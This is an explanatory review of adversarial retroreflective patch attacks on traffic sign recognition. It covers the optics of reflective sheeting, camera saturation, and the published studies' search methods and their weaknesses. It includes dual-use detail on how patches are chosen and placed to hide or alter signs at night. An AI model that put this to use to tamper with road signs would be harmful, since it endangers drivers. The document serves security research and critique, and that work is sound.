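# Reflective patch attacks on traffic sign recognition under headlights and changing light

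## Traffic sign recognition and patches that attack it

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) software finds and identifies traffic signs in a car's camera images. An adversarial patch is a sticker sized and placed to make a recognition model err. The adversarial retroreflective patch (ARP) is a recent variant that uses the reflective film that makes road signs shine at night. By day the film matches the colour of the sign beneath it. In the dark, an approaching car's headlights brighten the film and change how the sign appears in the car's camera images, so the software may miss the sign or mistake it for another.

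TSR is common in new cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found that at least thirteen use windscreen cameras for TSR. Often a misread sign only puts the wrong symbol on the dashboard, which an attentive driver can ignore. In other cars, the car acts on the reading. Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Trapped by Their Own Light*, give the example of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which uses it to stop at stop signs and keep to speed limits. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, point out that other sensors cannot correct a misread sign. LiDAR (ranging by laser) can detect a lorry ahead, for example, but cannot read the number on a speed limit sign.

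### What happens to a camera frame

The central component is an object detector, a neural network that locates and names objects in an image. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, describe how a popular one, YOLO v2, works. It lays a grid of 19 by 19 cells over the image and proposes five rectangular boxes for each cell, or 1,805 per frame. For each box, the network outputs a position and size, the probability that the box contains any object, and a probability for each of the 80 classes it can name. The software multiplies the object probability by the highest class probability and discards the box if the product falls below a threshold. Finally, it removes boxes that largely overlap others, so that one sign yields one box.

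Suppose a detector gives a box around a stop sign an object probability of 0.8 and a stop-sign probability of 0.9. The confidence score is their product, 0.72, which is high enough for the detector to report the sign. If a bright patch lowers the two probabilities to 0.5 and 0.7, the score drops to 0.35. The detector then misses the sign at a threshold of 0.4, the value used in the first study of the reflective patch, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues' *WIP: Adversarial Retroreflective Patches* (2024). It still reports the sign at a threshold of 0.3, the value used in the 2025 paper. An engineer could lower the threshold, but the detector would then report more signs that are not there.

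In a single-stage system, one detector both finds and names the sign. In a two-stage system, a detector finds the sign and crops it out of the frame, and a separate classifier names it. Tsuruoka and colleagues say the choice depends on how many kinds of sign the system must recognize. A single network is simpler and takes less computation, but it performs poorly when it has to tell apart hundreds of signs (one public dataset has 314 classes), so they expect single-stage systems mainly in cars whose driver must still supervise. Computer-vision papers also call some detectors "two-stage", notably Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then labels them. Such a detector both finds and names the sign, so the 2025 paper counts it as a single-stage system.

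A detector can miss a sign entirely, whereas a classifier assigns a label to every crop it receives, so its only possible error is a wrong label. When Tsuruoka and colleagues simulated attacks on two-stage systems, they supplied the correct crop themselves and tested only the classifier, so their results don't show how often the detector would have found the patched sign.

### Printed stickers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that a neural network gets it wrong. In the early ones, from 2013 onwards, researchers changed the pixel values of digital images. Someone at a roadside can't do that to a passing car's camera, so these attacks became a practical concern when researchers began altering the object itself.

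For traffic signs the founding work is Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), searches for a printed pattern δ that minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ J( f(x + T(M·δ)), y\* ) ]

M is a mask that confines the pattern to chosen parts of the sign, and the first term keeps the pattern small. NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. In the last term, f is the classifier, y\* is the wrong label the attacker wants, and J measures how far the classifier's output is from that label. E averages over many photographs x of the sign at different distances and angles, and T warps the pattern to fit each view. This averaging lets a single sticker keep working as a car approaches.

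The team put black and white stickers resembling graffiti on a stop sign, and the classifier labeled it "Speed Limit 45" in every stationary test image and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a moving car. It labeled the unaltered sign correctly throughout. But the test conditions favored the attack. The classifier was a small network the team had built for 17 kinds of sign, they had full access to its internals (a white-box attack), and they cropped each image by hand. When they cropped less exactly, the average success rate for producing the chosen wrong label fell to about 70%.

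Researchers soon disputed whether the result applied to detectors. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) argued that it did not. Detectors should be harder to fool because a sign can appear anywhere in the frame and at any size, and an attacker who wants to hide it must lower the score of every box that might contain it. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues designed stickers to minimise the highest stop-sign score in any box. The stickers hid a stop sign from YOLO v2 in 85% of video frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors, at distances up to about 9 metres. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, the sceptics had by then also fooled a detector, but only with large and obvious changes to the sign.

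The reflective patch studies use a distinction from this work between hiding and altering attacks. A hiding attack makes the recogniser miss the sign, while an altering attack makes it classify the sign as a different one. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term "altering attack". In a third type, the appearing attack, the recogniser detects a sign where none stands, but reflective patches have not been used that way so far. A car that misses a 30 km/h sign continues to follow the previous limit, whereas a car that reads it as 60 km/h follows a false limit.

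Commercial cars have proved harder to attack than research models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, but Wang and colleagues later found that most published sticker attacks had no effect on the production systems they tested.

### The gap that the reflective patch fills

A printed sticker is cheap and works unattended, but it is always visible and a road crew can peel it off. An attacker can switch a projector or laser on for one car and then off again, but somebody has to bring the equipment close to the sign, within 25 metres for the laser attack that Tsuruoka and colleagues use as their comparison. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe much the same tradeoff and add that optical attacks are expensive and sensitive to ambient light. They propose a printed patch that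 follows the sign's edge, where drivers look less.

Reflective film is another option because it sends light back towards its source (retroreflection). The victim's headlights activate the patch, and the camera is close enough to them to catch the returning light. The argument is that the attacker can therefore be miles away and that the sign looks ordinary by day.

Reflective film gives an attacker less control than a projector. A projector operator can choose which car to target, but film responds to any car with its headlights on. The attacker also cannot produce an arbitrary pattern, because the reflected colour depends on the film and the lamp. Infrared light offers another way around the dilemma. Kühr and colleagues mounted a spinning infrared display on the sign that an attacker can trigger remotely, though unlike film it needs a battery. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared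 Domain* (2025) also uses light that cameras detect but people cannot see.

### The assumed attacker

In both reflective patch papers, the attacker can touch the sign. In the 2024 version, the attacker photographs the sign at night under headlights, uses the photos to decide where film would do the most harm, sticks the film there and leaves.

The attacker mostly needs to know about the target car's hardware. The film's apparent brightness depends on the lamp and the camera, so Tsuruoka and colleagues assumed in 2024 that the attacker knows which camera and headlights the car has. For the 2025 paper, they measured film samples with the same kind of camera and lamp as the target's. They also assumed that the attacker can observe or estimate the heights of the sign and headlights and the level of ambient light. This is plausible for a popular car model but less so for mixed traffic, where the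 next car may have different lamps.

Neither paper assumes access to the model's internals. RP2 needed them because it calculates, pixel by pixel, which change would move the score most. The reflective patch has far fewer settings to choose, so a computer can try a placement on an image, note the resulting confidence score and try again. This black-box attack still needs the score, which a production car does not display. Against such a car, an attacker has to run the search on a substitute model and hope that the result carries over. Wang and colleagues treat this set-up as the realistic one for commercial systems. The label "black box" thus covers both an attacker who can query the target model freely and one who has never had access to it. Most of the success rates in the two papers come from patches fitted to the same model they were tested on.

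Tsuruoka and colleagues fear that a car could crash at a junction after missing a stop sign, or suddenly accelerate or brake after misreading a speed limit. This would happen only if it is dark enough, the car acts on the sign, and neither a map nor the driver corrects the error. The team did not test a car that drives itself using its own sign readings, saying that open-source driving software lacks a stable sign recogniser. The evidence therefore covers only how signs are read, and it is an inference that misreadings would lead to an accident.

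### One team's work

Tsuruoka and colleagues first presented the reflective patch attack in February 2024, at a symposium on vehicle security in San Diego. Their paper was a pilot study, labelled "WIP" for work in progress, and covered one stop sign, one red film, one small detector and a stationary camera. They treated every reflection as plain white and listed further work, including better modelling of the film, tests on classifiers, a study with human observers, trials on real vehicles and a defence with polarising filters.

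The November 2025 paper covers most of that list. The same seven authors, most of them at Waseda University in Tokyo and the University of California, Irvine, compared four films, simulated them physically, ran experiments outdoors and on the road, asked people to rate the signs, and tested two production cars.

Few others have studied reflective patch attacks. The only other reflective-material study that Tsuruoka and colleagues discuss, by Chen and colleagues in 2024, concerned pedestrian detection and was done entirely on a computer. In June 2026 Kühr and colleagues tabulated sticker, projector, laser and infrared attacks for comparison with their own, but did not include the reflective patch. No outside group appears to have repeated the tests on signs. The team that invented the attack also chose the signs, films and conditions, though that is no reason to distrust the results.

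### Two failure rates

The attack success rate is the share of images or drives in which the recogniser misses or misreads the attacked sign. This rate alone does not show the attack's effect, because recognisers also fail on unaltered signs, especially at night. The benign failure rate is the share of images or drives in which the recogniser misses or misreads the unaltered sign.

Take two recognisers and show each 100 images of a bare sign and 100 of a patched one:

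| | Bare sign: failures | Patched sign: failures | Extra failures with the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser A | 2 | 60 | 58 |
| Recogniser B | 50 | 60 | 10 |

The attack success rate is 60% in both cases, although the patch greatly reduced the accuracy of a good recogniser in one and had little effect on a poor recogniser in the other.

The 2017 formula by Eykholt and colleagues counts an attack as successful only if the classifier correctly read the bare sign photographed from the same position. If every image that fails without the patch also fails with it, this correction gives a success rate of 58 out of 98 (59%) for recogniser A and 10 out of 50 (20%) for recogniser B. Tsuruoka and colleagues define success without this condition, so readers have to look up failures on the bare sign separately.

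In the pilot's physical test, Tsuruoka and colleagues reported that the patch attack succeeded in 90% of cases at 5 metres and 50% at 7 metres. The detector also missed the bare sign in 15% of cases at 5 metres and 45% at 7 metres, so the patch had a real effect at 5 metres but a barely distinguishable one at 7. With the patch, the failure rate rose from 5% to 60% for one production car and from 10% to 75% for the other.

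A patch's success rate per frame also cannot be used as its success rate per drive, because the outcome depends on how the car combines frames. Suppose a patch hides the sign in 90% of frames and the car captures 20 frames on its approach. If the car takes a majority vote, as Eykholt and colleagues assumed, it will almost certainly miss the sign. If it stores a sign after one correct reading, which Wang and colleagues found to be common in production systems, the attack has to succeed in all 20 frames. If the frames were independent, the chance of that would be 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. Successive frames look alike, so the true figure is probably higher.

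## How light and angle decide what the camera sees

How strongly a reflective patch alters a frame depends on the kind of surface, the grade of the film, the surrounding light, and the positions of the lamp, sign and camera. Most of these change as the car approaches.

### One ray and three surfaces

Suppose a car is 40 metres from a sign that stands 3 metres to the right of its path and squarely faces the traffic. A ray from the headlamp strikes the sign 4.3 degrees from the perpendicular, and this angle is called the entrance angle. Tsuruoka and colleagues distinguished three things a surface can do with such a ray.

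Matte paint scatters light in many directions, which is called diffuse reflection. Very little of that light reaches the camera, but some always does, so a matte sign looks about equally bright from anywhere in front of it.

A mirror reflects the ray at the same angle on the other side of the perpendicular, which is called specular reflection. The ray came from 3 metres to the left of the sign, so when it is level with the car again, it is 3 metres to the right of the sign and 6 metres from the headlamp. At 20 metres the entrance angle is larger, but the ray still misses by 6 metres. For a mirror-like patch to work, the sign has to be turned slightly towards the car. At a turn of 4.3 degrees, a mirror 20 cm wide would reflect the headlamp's light onto the camera when the car was about 40 metres away, and would keep it there for less than 3 metres of driving, which takes a fifth of a second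 at 50 km/h. This calculation treats the lamp as a point and ignores differences in height.

Retroreflective film sends light back towards the headlamp over a wide range of entrance angles. It spreads the returning light into a narrow cone; otherwise all the light would end up at the lamp and nobody would see it. The driver's eyes and the camera are close enough to the lamp to be inside the cone. They stay inside it for most of the approach, which is why film suits this attack and a mirror does not. A pedestrian 5 metres to the side of the car is about 7 degrees from the centre of the cone and sees little of the light. The driver's eyes are roughly as close to the lamps as the camera is, so a patch that is bright in the camera image also looks bright to the driver.

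### Beads and prisms

Retroreflective sheeting consists of a surface film, a layer of tiny retroreflectors and an adhesive backing. According to the Manual of Traffic Signs, pigments or a translucent coloured overlay give the sheeting its colour. Headlamp light passes through the coloured material on the way in and again on the way out. Red sheeting therefore returns mostly red light, and much less light in total than white sheeting of the same grade.

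Glass-bead sheeting retroreflects light with small glass spheres. Light bends as it enters a bead, converges near the back, reflects off the material behind, and bends again as it leaves, returning roughly parallel to its original path. For a bead in air, light from a distant lamp converges exactly on the back surface if the glass has a refractive index of about 2. Commercial beads have indices from about 1.5 to 1.9, so the focus is imperfect, which helps spread the returning light.

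In microprismatic sheeting, each retroreflector has three small faces that meet at right angles, like the inside corner of a box. A ray's direction can be written as three numbers (a, b, c), one for each face. Reflection from the first face reverses the sign of the first number, giving (−a, b, c). The second face gives (−a, −b, c) and the third gives (−a, −b, −c), which is the opposite of the original direction. This works for any ray that strikes all three faces.

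Many prisms are truncated, with a triangular opening, and light that enters near the tips of the triangle misses one of the faces and escapes instead of returning to its source. The sheeting manufacturer Avery Dennison describes full-cube prisms as more efficient for this reason. Rays that arrive at a steep slant can also miss a face. The sheeting returns light to its source only within the range of angles for which it was designed, although Tsuruoka and colleagues write in their 2025 paper that the patches do so regardless of the angle at which the light arrives.

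### Grades of sheeting

Engineers compare sheeting by its coefficient of retroreflection. A coefficient of 250 means that one square metre of film, lit with one lux, sends light back towards the observer with an intensity of 250 candelas. The figure is meaningful only with the entrance and observation angles used to measure it. The observation angle is the angle between the light source and the observer as seen from the sign. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) gives the usual test angles as −4 and +30 degrees for entrance and 0.2 and 0.5 degrees for observation. Tilting the sample by 4 degrees keeps mirror-like glare from its smooth surface out of the reading.

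The American standards body ASTM sorts sheeting into numbered types in its D4956 specification. The table gives the minimum coefficients for new film at an observation angle of 0.2 degrees and an entrance angle of −4 degrees, and the averages that FHWA used for new white sheeting. All are in candelas per lux per square metre.

| Type | Usual construction | Minimum, white | Minimum, red | Average, new white |
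|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Glass beads or microprisms | 70 | 14 | 100 |
| II | Glass beads or microprisms | 140 | 30 | 175 |
| III | Glass beads or microprisms | 250 | 45 | 315 |
| IV | Microprisms | 360 | 65 | – |
| VIII | Microprisms | 700 | 105 | 800 |
| IX | Microprisms | 380 | 76 | 450 |
| XI | Microprisms | 580 | 87 | – |

The minimums come from the 2009 edition of ASTM's *Standard Specification for Retroreflective Sheeting for Traffic Control*, as given in an FHWA table that the supplier SignWarehouse reproduces. SignWarehouse found the values for Types I to IV, VIII and IX unchanged between the 2004 and 2019 editions, but it has not checked them against the current edition (2026).

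A higher type number does not mean a brighter film. Type IX has about half the minimum of Type VIII because its makers designed it for larger observation angles, and the table's single pair of angles does not show its advantage there. ASTM (2009) assigned types by performance and allowed any construction that met the requirements, although Tsuruoka and colleagues list Types I to III simply as glass-bead grades.

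Road authorities use different retroreflective films on their signs. More than 28 US states use Type XI for warning and regulatory signs and 18 use other types, according to research by the manufacturer 3M cited in the California transport department's *Evaluation of Type XI Retroreflective Sheeting for White Background Signs* (2026). Two of the three large manufacturers have stopped making Type IX. The signs around a patch of a given film will therefore be brighter in some places than in others.

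### From headlamp to brightness

What a camera pixel responds to is luminance, the light that a surface sends towards the viewer per unit of its area, in candelas per square metre (cd/m²). Take a headlamp that sends 2,000 candelas towards a sign 40 metres away. The light reaching the sign is the intensity divided by the square of the distance:

E = 2,000 / 40² = 1.25 lux

White film with a coefficient of 250 multiplies this directly:

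L = 250 × 1.25 ≈ 312 cd/m²

Matte white paint that reflects 80% of the light spreads it over the whole half-space in front of it, which brings in a factor of π:

L = 0.8 × 1.25 / π ≈ 0.3 cd/m²

The film looks about a thousand times brighter than the paint because it concentrates nearly all the light it reflects into a narrow cone that contains the car.

In 10,000 lux of daylight, the matte paint has a luminance of about 2,500 cd/m², so the 0.3 added by the headlamp is negligible. If the film scatters daylight as well as the paint does, it also starts at 2,500, and the headlamp raises it by 12% to about 2,800. In the dark, the headlamp raises it from almost nothing to 312. The film returns the same amount of the headlamp's light day and night, but it looks ordinary by day because the sun supplies so much more light.

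The 2,000 candelas are an assumption, and the real figure varies widely. A dipped beam points down at the road, so signs get only the light that spills above it. 3M's representative told Caltrans that, according to a 2019 study, newer headlamps send less light towards signs than towards road markings. The pilot study of the patch used a motorcycle headlamp mounted level with the centre of the stop sign and pointed straight at it, which probably lit the sign more strongly than a car's dipped beam would. The 2025 paper gives a figure of 3,400 lumens, but lumens measure the lamp's total light output, not the amount that reaches the sign. According to FHWA, a sign's luminance also depends on dew or frost on the sheeting, rain, fog and the windscreen, among other things.

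### A red patch on a red sign

Comparing reflective film with matte paint shows how the film works, but hardly any road signs are matte. According to FHWA, the US manual on traffic signs has for decades required regulatory signs to be retroreflective or illuminated so that they show the same shape and a similar colour by day and by night. Headlights therefore brighten the whole sign, and a patch stands out only if it returns more or less light than the surrounding sheeting, or light of a different colour.

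A stop sign might have a face of new red Type I film and a patch of red Type XI film. Their minimum coefficients of retroreflection are 14 and 87. The same headlamp, still 40 metres away, would add 17.5 cd/m² to the face and about 109 cd/m² to the patch. If both films also scatter 5% of the surrounding light, that light would add the same amount to each.

| Surrounding light | Face (cd/m²) | Patch (cd/m²) | Patch relative to face |
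|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 lux, daylight | 177 | 268 | 1.5 times |
| 900 lux, dusk | 32 | 123 | 3.9 times |
| None | 18 | 109 | 6.2 times |

At dusk the headlamp already contributes most of the patch's brightness, well before the sky is dark. Outdoors, Tsuruoka and colleagues found that their stop-sign attack became effective at around 900 lux, about twenty minutes before sunset. The headlamp's large share of the brightness explains why the attack can work before nightfall, but the arithmetic alone doesn't give the threshold, which also depends on the recogniser.

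The ratios depend on the sign as much as on the patch. If the sign face were also Type XI sheeting with the same coefficient, the ratio would be 1 in any light and the patch would add no contrast. The contrast grows as a sign ages and its sheeting fades. Researchers advising FHWA recommended keeping a stop sign's red sheeting above a coefficient of 7 in service. In the dark, the same patch would be about twelve times as bright as a face that had faded to this level.

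Under the same recommendations, the white letters should have a coefficient of at least 35 and return more than three times as much light as the red background. A red patch with a coefficient of 87 would return more light than letters that had faded to 35, and at that spot it would reverse the sign's usual pattern of light letters on a darker background.

A patch can also be darker than the sign. White Type I film returns 70 where the white Type XI sign around it returns 580, or about eight times as much, so the patch looks grey under headlights even though both materials look white by day. A success rate measured on one sign therefore applies to that pair of materials, and not to the same patch on a newer, older or higher-grade sign.

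### Angles during the approach

The coefficients used so far apply at an observation angle of 0.2 degrees. For a camera at a distance s from the headlamp and a sign at a distance d, the angle is arctan(s/d). With the camera 50 cm from the lamp, it develops as follows:

| Distance to the sign | Observation angle | Headlight on the sign, relative to 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 143 m | 0.2° | 0.1 times |
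| 57 m | 0.5° | 0.8 times |
| 50 m | 0.6° | 1 |
| 30 m | 1.0° | 2.8 times |
| 15 m | 1.9° | 11 times |

Both standard test angles correspond to distances beyond 50 metres, but the road tests of the patch took place between 50 and 15 metres. Returned light falls as the observation angle grows, so the published coefficients and the worked examples above overstate what the camera receives over that stretch. Half a metre is also a modest separation between headlamp and camera. A windscreen camera 60 cm above a headlamp and 60 cm to one side of it is 85 cm away, which makes the angle 1.0 degree at 50 metres and 3.2 degrees at 15. Each of the car's two headlamps has its own pair of angles. The angles are larger still for a lorry, because its windscreen is high above its lamps.

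The last column of the table works in the opposite direction. If the lamp's intensity towards the sign stays constant, the light on the sign increases with the inverse square of the distance, so a car at 15 metres lights it eleven times as strongly as one at 50. The patch then dims over that stretch only if its coefficient falls to less than an eleventh of its value at 50 metres. But the intensity does change, because a roadside sign moves up and out of the beam as the car approaches. Whether a patch brightens or fades therefore depends on the changes in distance, coefficient and intensity, and can differ between films and headlamps.

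Tsuruoka and colleagues argue that distance makes almost no difference to the film's reflectance. They write it as

r = πR′ / (cos β · cos γ)

where R′ is the coefficient of retroreflection, β the entrance angle and γ the viewing angle, which in their derivation runs from the sign's perpendicular to the line of sight. For a typical position beside the road, both cosines stay close to 1, and r varies by less than 2% between 15 and 50 metres. The calculation of the cosines is sound, but it treats R′ as a constant. FHWA's account contradicts that assumption. The coefficient changes with both the entrance and the observation angle, and in the situations most common on the road the observation angle has the greater effect. The derivation contains no term for it.

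Their calibration has a related weakness. They photographed the films from 15 metres because ASTM's laboratory test uses that distance. But a laboratory has to place its light meter about 5 cm from the lamp to get an observation angle of 0.2 degrees at 15 metres. A car's camera is much farther from the headlamp, so at the same distance from the sign it sees the film at perhaps ten times that angle.

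The outdoor experiments hint that this matters. When the team raised the camera 50 cm above the headlamp, its stop-sign attack on a two-stage system failed completely, but its attacks on a speed limit sign worked as well as before. The team attributed weaker results at close range to steep angles that reduce the light reaching the patch. But the observation angle also grows at close range, which would weaken the returning light, and the experiment did not separate the two causes.

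### The colours a camera recorded

Tsuruoka and colleagues measured how four red films appear to a camera in 600 lux of ambient light and at night under a 3,400-lumen headlamp. They recorded each colour as red, green and blue values between 0 and 255.

| Film | Day colour | Night colour under headlight | Day-to-night difference | Night difference from white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass-bead, Type I | 110, 47, 25 | 255, 246, 80 | 252 | 175 |
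| Microprismatic, Type III/IV | 86, 33, 17 | 252, 244, 156 | 303 | 100 |
| Microprismatic, Type VIII | 93, 39, 24 | 255, 255, 189 | 316 | 66 |
| Microprismatic, Type XI | 94, 36, 18 | 255, 255, 254 | 360 | 0.6 |

Each difference is the straight-line distance between two colours, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences in their red, green and blue values. Black and white are 442 apart. The films change colour far more between day and night than the printed RP2 stickers change a sign's colour; the paper gives a distance of 90 for the stickers. By day, the films were between 12 and 38 away from the stop sign's red, and the glass-bead film was the closest match.

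At night none of the four films looks red. The glass-bead film looks yellow, the next two look paler yellow, and the Type XI film looks white, because the camera's pixels saturate. A pixel gathers light during the exposure, and once its value reaches the maximum, here 255, more light doesn't raise it.

The Type XI film's day colour shows how this turns red into white. Suppose that pixel values rose in proportion to the light. Seven times as much light would turn (94, 36, 18) into (658, 252, 126). The camera cannot record values above 255, so it stores (255, 252, 126), which is yellow. With fourteen times as much light, green also exceeds the limit and blue almost reaches it, giving (255, 255, 252), which is practically white. The film still reflects mostly red light, but the camera can no longer register the difference between the channels. Real cameras apply a tone curve, so the exact factors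 would differ, but the channels would still reach the limit in the same order.

The pilot study assumed plain white reflections. This is almost exactly right for the Type XI film under this lamp but badly wrong for the glass-bead film, so the team modelled each film's colour separately in its later simulations.

Where saturation sets in depends on the exposure, meaning how much light the camera admits and how strongly it amplifies the signal. Most cameras adjust this automatically to the scene. The stop sign from the earlier example shows the effect, again with pixel values in proportion to luminance:

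| Scene and exposure | Face | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight; camera saturates at 3,000 cd/m² | 15 | 23 |
| Night; camera saturates at 100 cd/m² | 45 | 255 |
| Night; camera saturates at 200 cd/m² | 22 | 139 |

By day the camera admits little light, and the patch differs from the sign face by 8 steps out of 255. On a dark road at night, the camera admits more light and the difference grows to 210. With the same sign, patch and headlamp, halving the night exposure brings the patch back within the camera's range and roughly halves the difference. A camera that sets its exposure for the dark road will therefore record a patch with more contrast than one that sets it for the bright sign. Many automotive cameras also combine short and long exposures into a single image to keep both bright and dark areas within range.

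The night colours in the table of films therefore depend on the film, the lamp, the distance and the camera setting. Once a channel reaches 255, its value is only a lower limit on the light that came back, and two films that both appear white could still differ widely in brightness. The "day" colours were measured at 600 lux, which is dimmer than the dusk in the worked example and dim enough for the stop-sign attack to work once the headlights are on, so they describe the films without headlights rather than in full daylight.

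The table also covers only the films. It has no night reading of the stop sign's red face, which the same headlamp would have brightened too. The difference of 360 between day and night measures how far the film departed from its own daytime colour. The recogniser processes one frame at a time, so the relevant difference is between the patch and the rest of the sign in that frame, and this may be considerably smaller.

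## Designing and testing patches in simulation

Finding a patch that fools a recogniser takes many attempts, and photographing each one on a real sign at night would take too long. In both studies the team therefore searched on a computer and then built only a few patches. For the pilot they added reflections to photographs, and for the 2025 paper they rendered the whole scene.

### Painting white cells on photographs

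For the pilot, Tsuruoka and colleagues photographed a 30-inch stop sign at night under a headlamp, 20 times at each distance and angle. YOLOv3-tiny, a small detector, located the sign in each picture. The software then divided the box around the sign into 10 rows and 5 columns. Each of the 50 cells could hold one patch, which the software simulated by painting the cell white.

Fifty cells, each full or empty, allow about 10¹⁵ patterns, so the team used beam search with a width of 3. A beam search usually fills one cell at a time. It tests every possible next cell, keeps the three patterns that give the lowest detector confidence, and extends only those. Each round takes at most about 150 tests, but the search can miss a good pattern whose first cells barely lower the confidence on their own.

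The team ran the search on a single photograph, taken from 5 metres straight ahead, and painted the same cells in all the other photographs. The detector missed the sign in 25% of the pictures at 3 metres, 80% at 5 metres and 100% at 7 metres. It missed 80% of those taken at 5 metres from 30 degrees to one side, but only 10% from 30 degrees to the other side.

These figures were poor predictors of how real film behaved. The painted patch worked best at 7 metres, where the real one succeeded only half the time. But the real patch did better than the painted one at three of the five camera positions, so white paint did not consistently exaggerate the attack. The method also had the advantage over the later one that the sign's sheeting, the lamp and the camera's exposure were all real, and only the patch was artificial.

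### A mirror that always faces the camera

For the 2025 paper, Tsuruoka and colleagues built the scene in Blender, a free 3D graphics program. They first photographed the films from 15 metres, using the same type of camera and headlamp as the target, then adjusted virtual films to match the photographs.

Blender can render matte and mirror-like surfaces but has no setting for retroreflection, which sends light back to its source. A flat mirror does this only when it faces the source squarely, so the team had Blender treat each point of the patch as a mirror facing the source. This changes only the direction Blender uses to calculate the reflection, and the patch still lies flat on the sign.

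The team describe the imaginary mirror as perpendicular to the incoming light, but they set its direction with a Blender quantity called "Incoming", which points towards the viewing point, according to the *Geometry Node* page of Blender's manual. The mirror therefore faces the camera, not the headlamp. This makes almost no difference to the picture, because the brightness in this kind of shading depends mainly on the angle between the mirror's perpendicular and the direction halfway between lamp and camera. That angle is half the observation angle whether the mirror faces the lamp or the camera.

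Three settings then determine how the virtual film looks. The first is the tint, which the team calculated from reference data on the colours that the surface reflects and the lamp emits:

(X, Y, Z) = k Σ S(λ) R(λ) (x̄(λ), ȳ(λ), z̄(λ))

S is the lamp's light at wavelength λ, R is the share of that light the surface reflects, and x̄, ȳ and z̄ describe the eye's response to colour. The sum runs over the visible spectrum, and k sets the overall scale.

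The second setting is the strength of the reflection, called "IoR Level" in Blender. Here the team used the film's coefficient of retroreflection, R′, multiplied by π and divided by the two cosines discussed earlier. The third is roughness, which spreads the reflection out. They could not measure it directly, so they chose the value ρ that brought the rendered colour closest to the photographed one:

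ρ = argmin ‖C_real − C_simulated‖

### Weak points in the optics

When the camera saturates, as it did with the Type XI film, the photograph barely constrains the roughness estimate. Any roughness that makes the virtual film bright enough to look white fits the photographed colour about equally well.

The strength setting is harder to follow because the team do not explain how they converted their formula's result into a Blender value. According to the manual page *Principled BSDF*, the setting, IOR Level, runs from 0 to 1. A value of 0.5 leaves the reflection unchanged, and 1 doubles it for light that arrives head-on. Blender's default material resembles glass, which reflects 4% of such light according to documentation distributed by Debian, so the setting can raise that to about 8%. But the team's formula gives a value of about 273 for red film with a coefficient of 87. IOR Level controls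 a different quantity from this value, which compares the film with an ideal matte white surface and can be far above 1 because film concentrates light.

The renderings may still have been accurate at 15 metres. A weak mirror can look as bright as strong film if it is smooth enough, so the fitted roughness may have compensated for a wrong strength at that distance. But the same roughness would also determine how quickly the patch dims as the observation angle grows, and photographs from one distance cannot confirm that the simulated dimming is correct.

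The headlamp's brightness is also uncertain. The team calculated it by spreading the lamp's 3,400 lumens evenly over the circle that the beam lights at 15 metres. They give the beam's spread as 5 radians, or 286 degrees, which is impossible for a headlamp, so they probably meant 5 degrees. At 5 degrees, the sign would receive about 630 lux, some seventy times what the 2,000-candela beam in the earlier worked example would supply at that distance. If they did enter 5 radians, the formula would spread the light over an area about 1,500 times as large.

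The patch's contrast in simulation also depends on the material of the rest of the sign. The team describe how they fitted the patch films but not how they modelled the sign's own sheeting, and they treat an ordinary sign surface as a diffuse reflector when they explain their polarising defence. A bright red patch might return six times as much light as the face of a new retroreflective stop sign, but it would return thousands of times as much as matte red paint. If the virtual sign was matte, the simulation gave the patch far more contrast than it would have on most roads.

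The team used this one calibration for the whole approach because they argued that distance hardly matters, but their argument omits the observation angle. 3M, which makes the study's Type XI film, rates it separately at observation angles of 0.5 and 1.0 degrees, which represent medium and short road distances. The 15-metre distance comes from ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Coefficient of Retroreflection of Retroreflective Sheeting*, whose results relate to the human eye and a tungsten lamp, whereas the simulation used a camera and the spectrum of a white LED.

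The digital success rates all come from a scene at 15 metres, so the distance argument does not affect them directly, but it becomes a problem when someone uses them to predict results at longer distances.

### What the search minimises

The pilot's search could only fill or skip cells of a fixed size. The later one chooses the position (x, y), width W and height H of a patch freely. For every candidate, Blender renders the sign by day and at night under headlights, and the recogniser returns its confidence in the true sign, c, for each image. The search looks for

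min over x, y, W, H of E[ c(X_night) − α · c(X_day) ]

subject to W · H ≤ MPR · W_box · H_box

The first term rewards a patch that lowers the recogniser's confidence at night, and the second rewards one that leaves it high by day. The team found that equal weights (α = 1) worked best. E averages over random changes in lighting and camera angle, much as in RP2. The last line limits the patch's area to a share, called the patch-area ratio, of the rectangle around the sign.

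Suppose one patch gives a confidence of 0.2 at night and 0.9 by day, for a total of 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. Another gives 0.1 at night and 0.5 by day, for a total of −0.4. The search selects the first patch because its total is lower, although the second gives a slightly lower confidence at night.

Tsuruoka and colleagues call the daytime term a "stealth loss", but it only measures whether software can still read the sign. They matched the colour separately in Blender, by giving the patch the colour of the surface beneath it, and used a survey to test whether people notice the patch. The formula doesn't specify a wrong label, so it treats a 65 mph sign misread as 60 the same as one misread as 35, even though the consequences for a car would be quite different.

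The formula also does not use the detector's threshold, so a patch can improve the total a great deal and still leave the confidence just high enough for the detector to report the sign. The search therefore optimises a close proxy for the attack success rate.

The team used a tree-structured Parzen estimator to choose the next candidate. This method sorts the settings already tried into a better and a worse group and estimates how densely each group covers the possible positions and sizes. It then picks a setting that is common in the better group and rare in the worse one, renders it, and sorts again.

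### The recognisers and their accuracy

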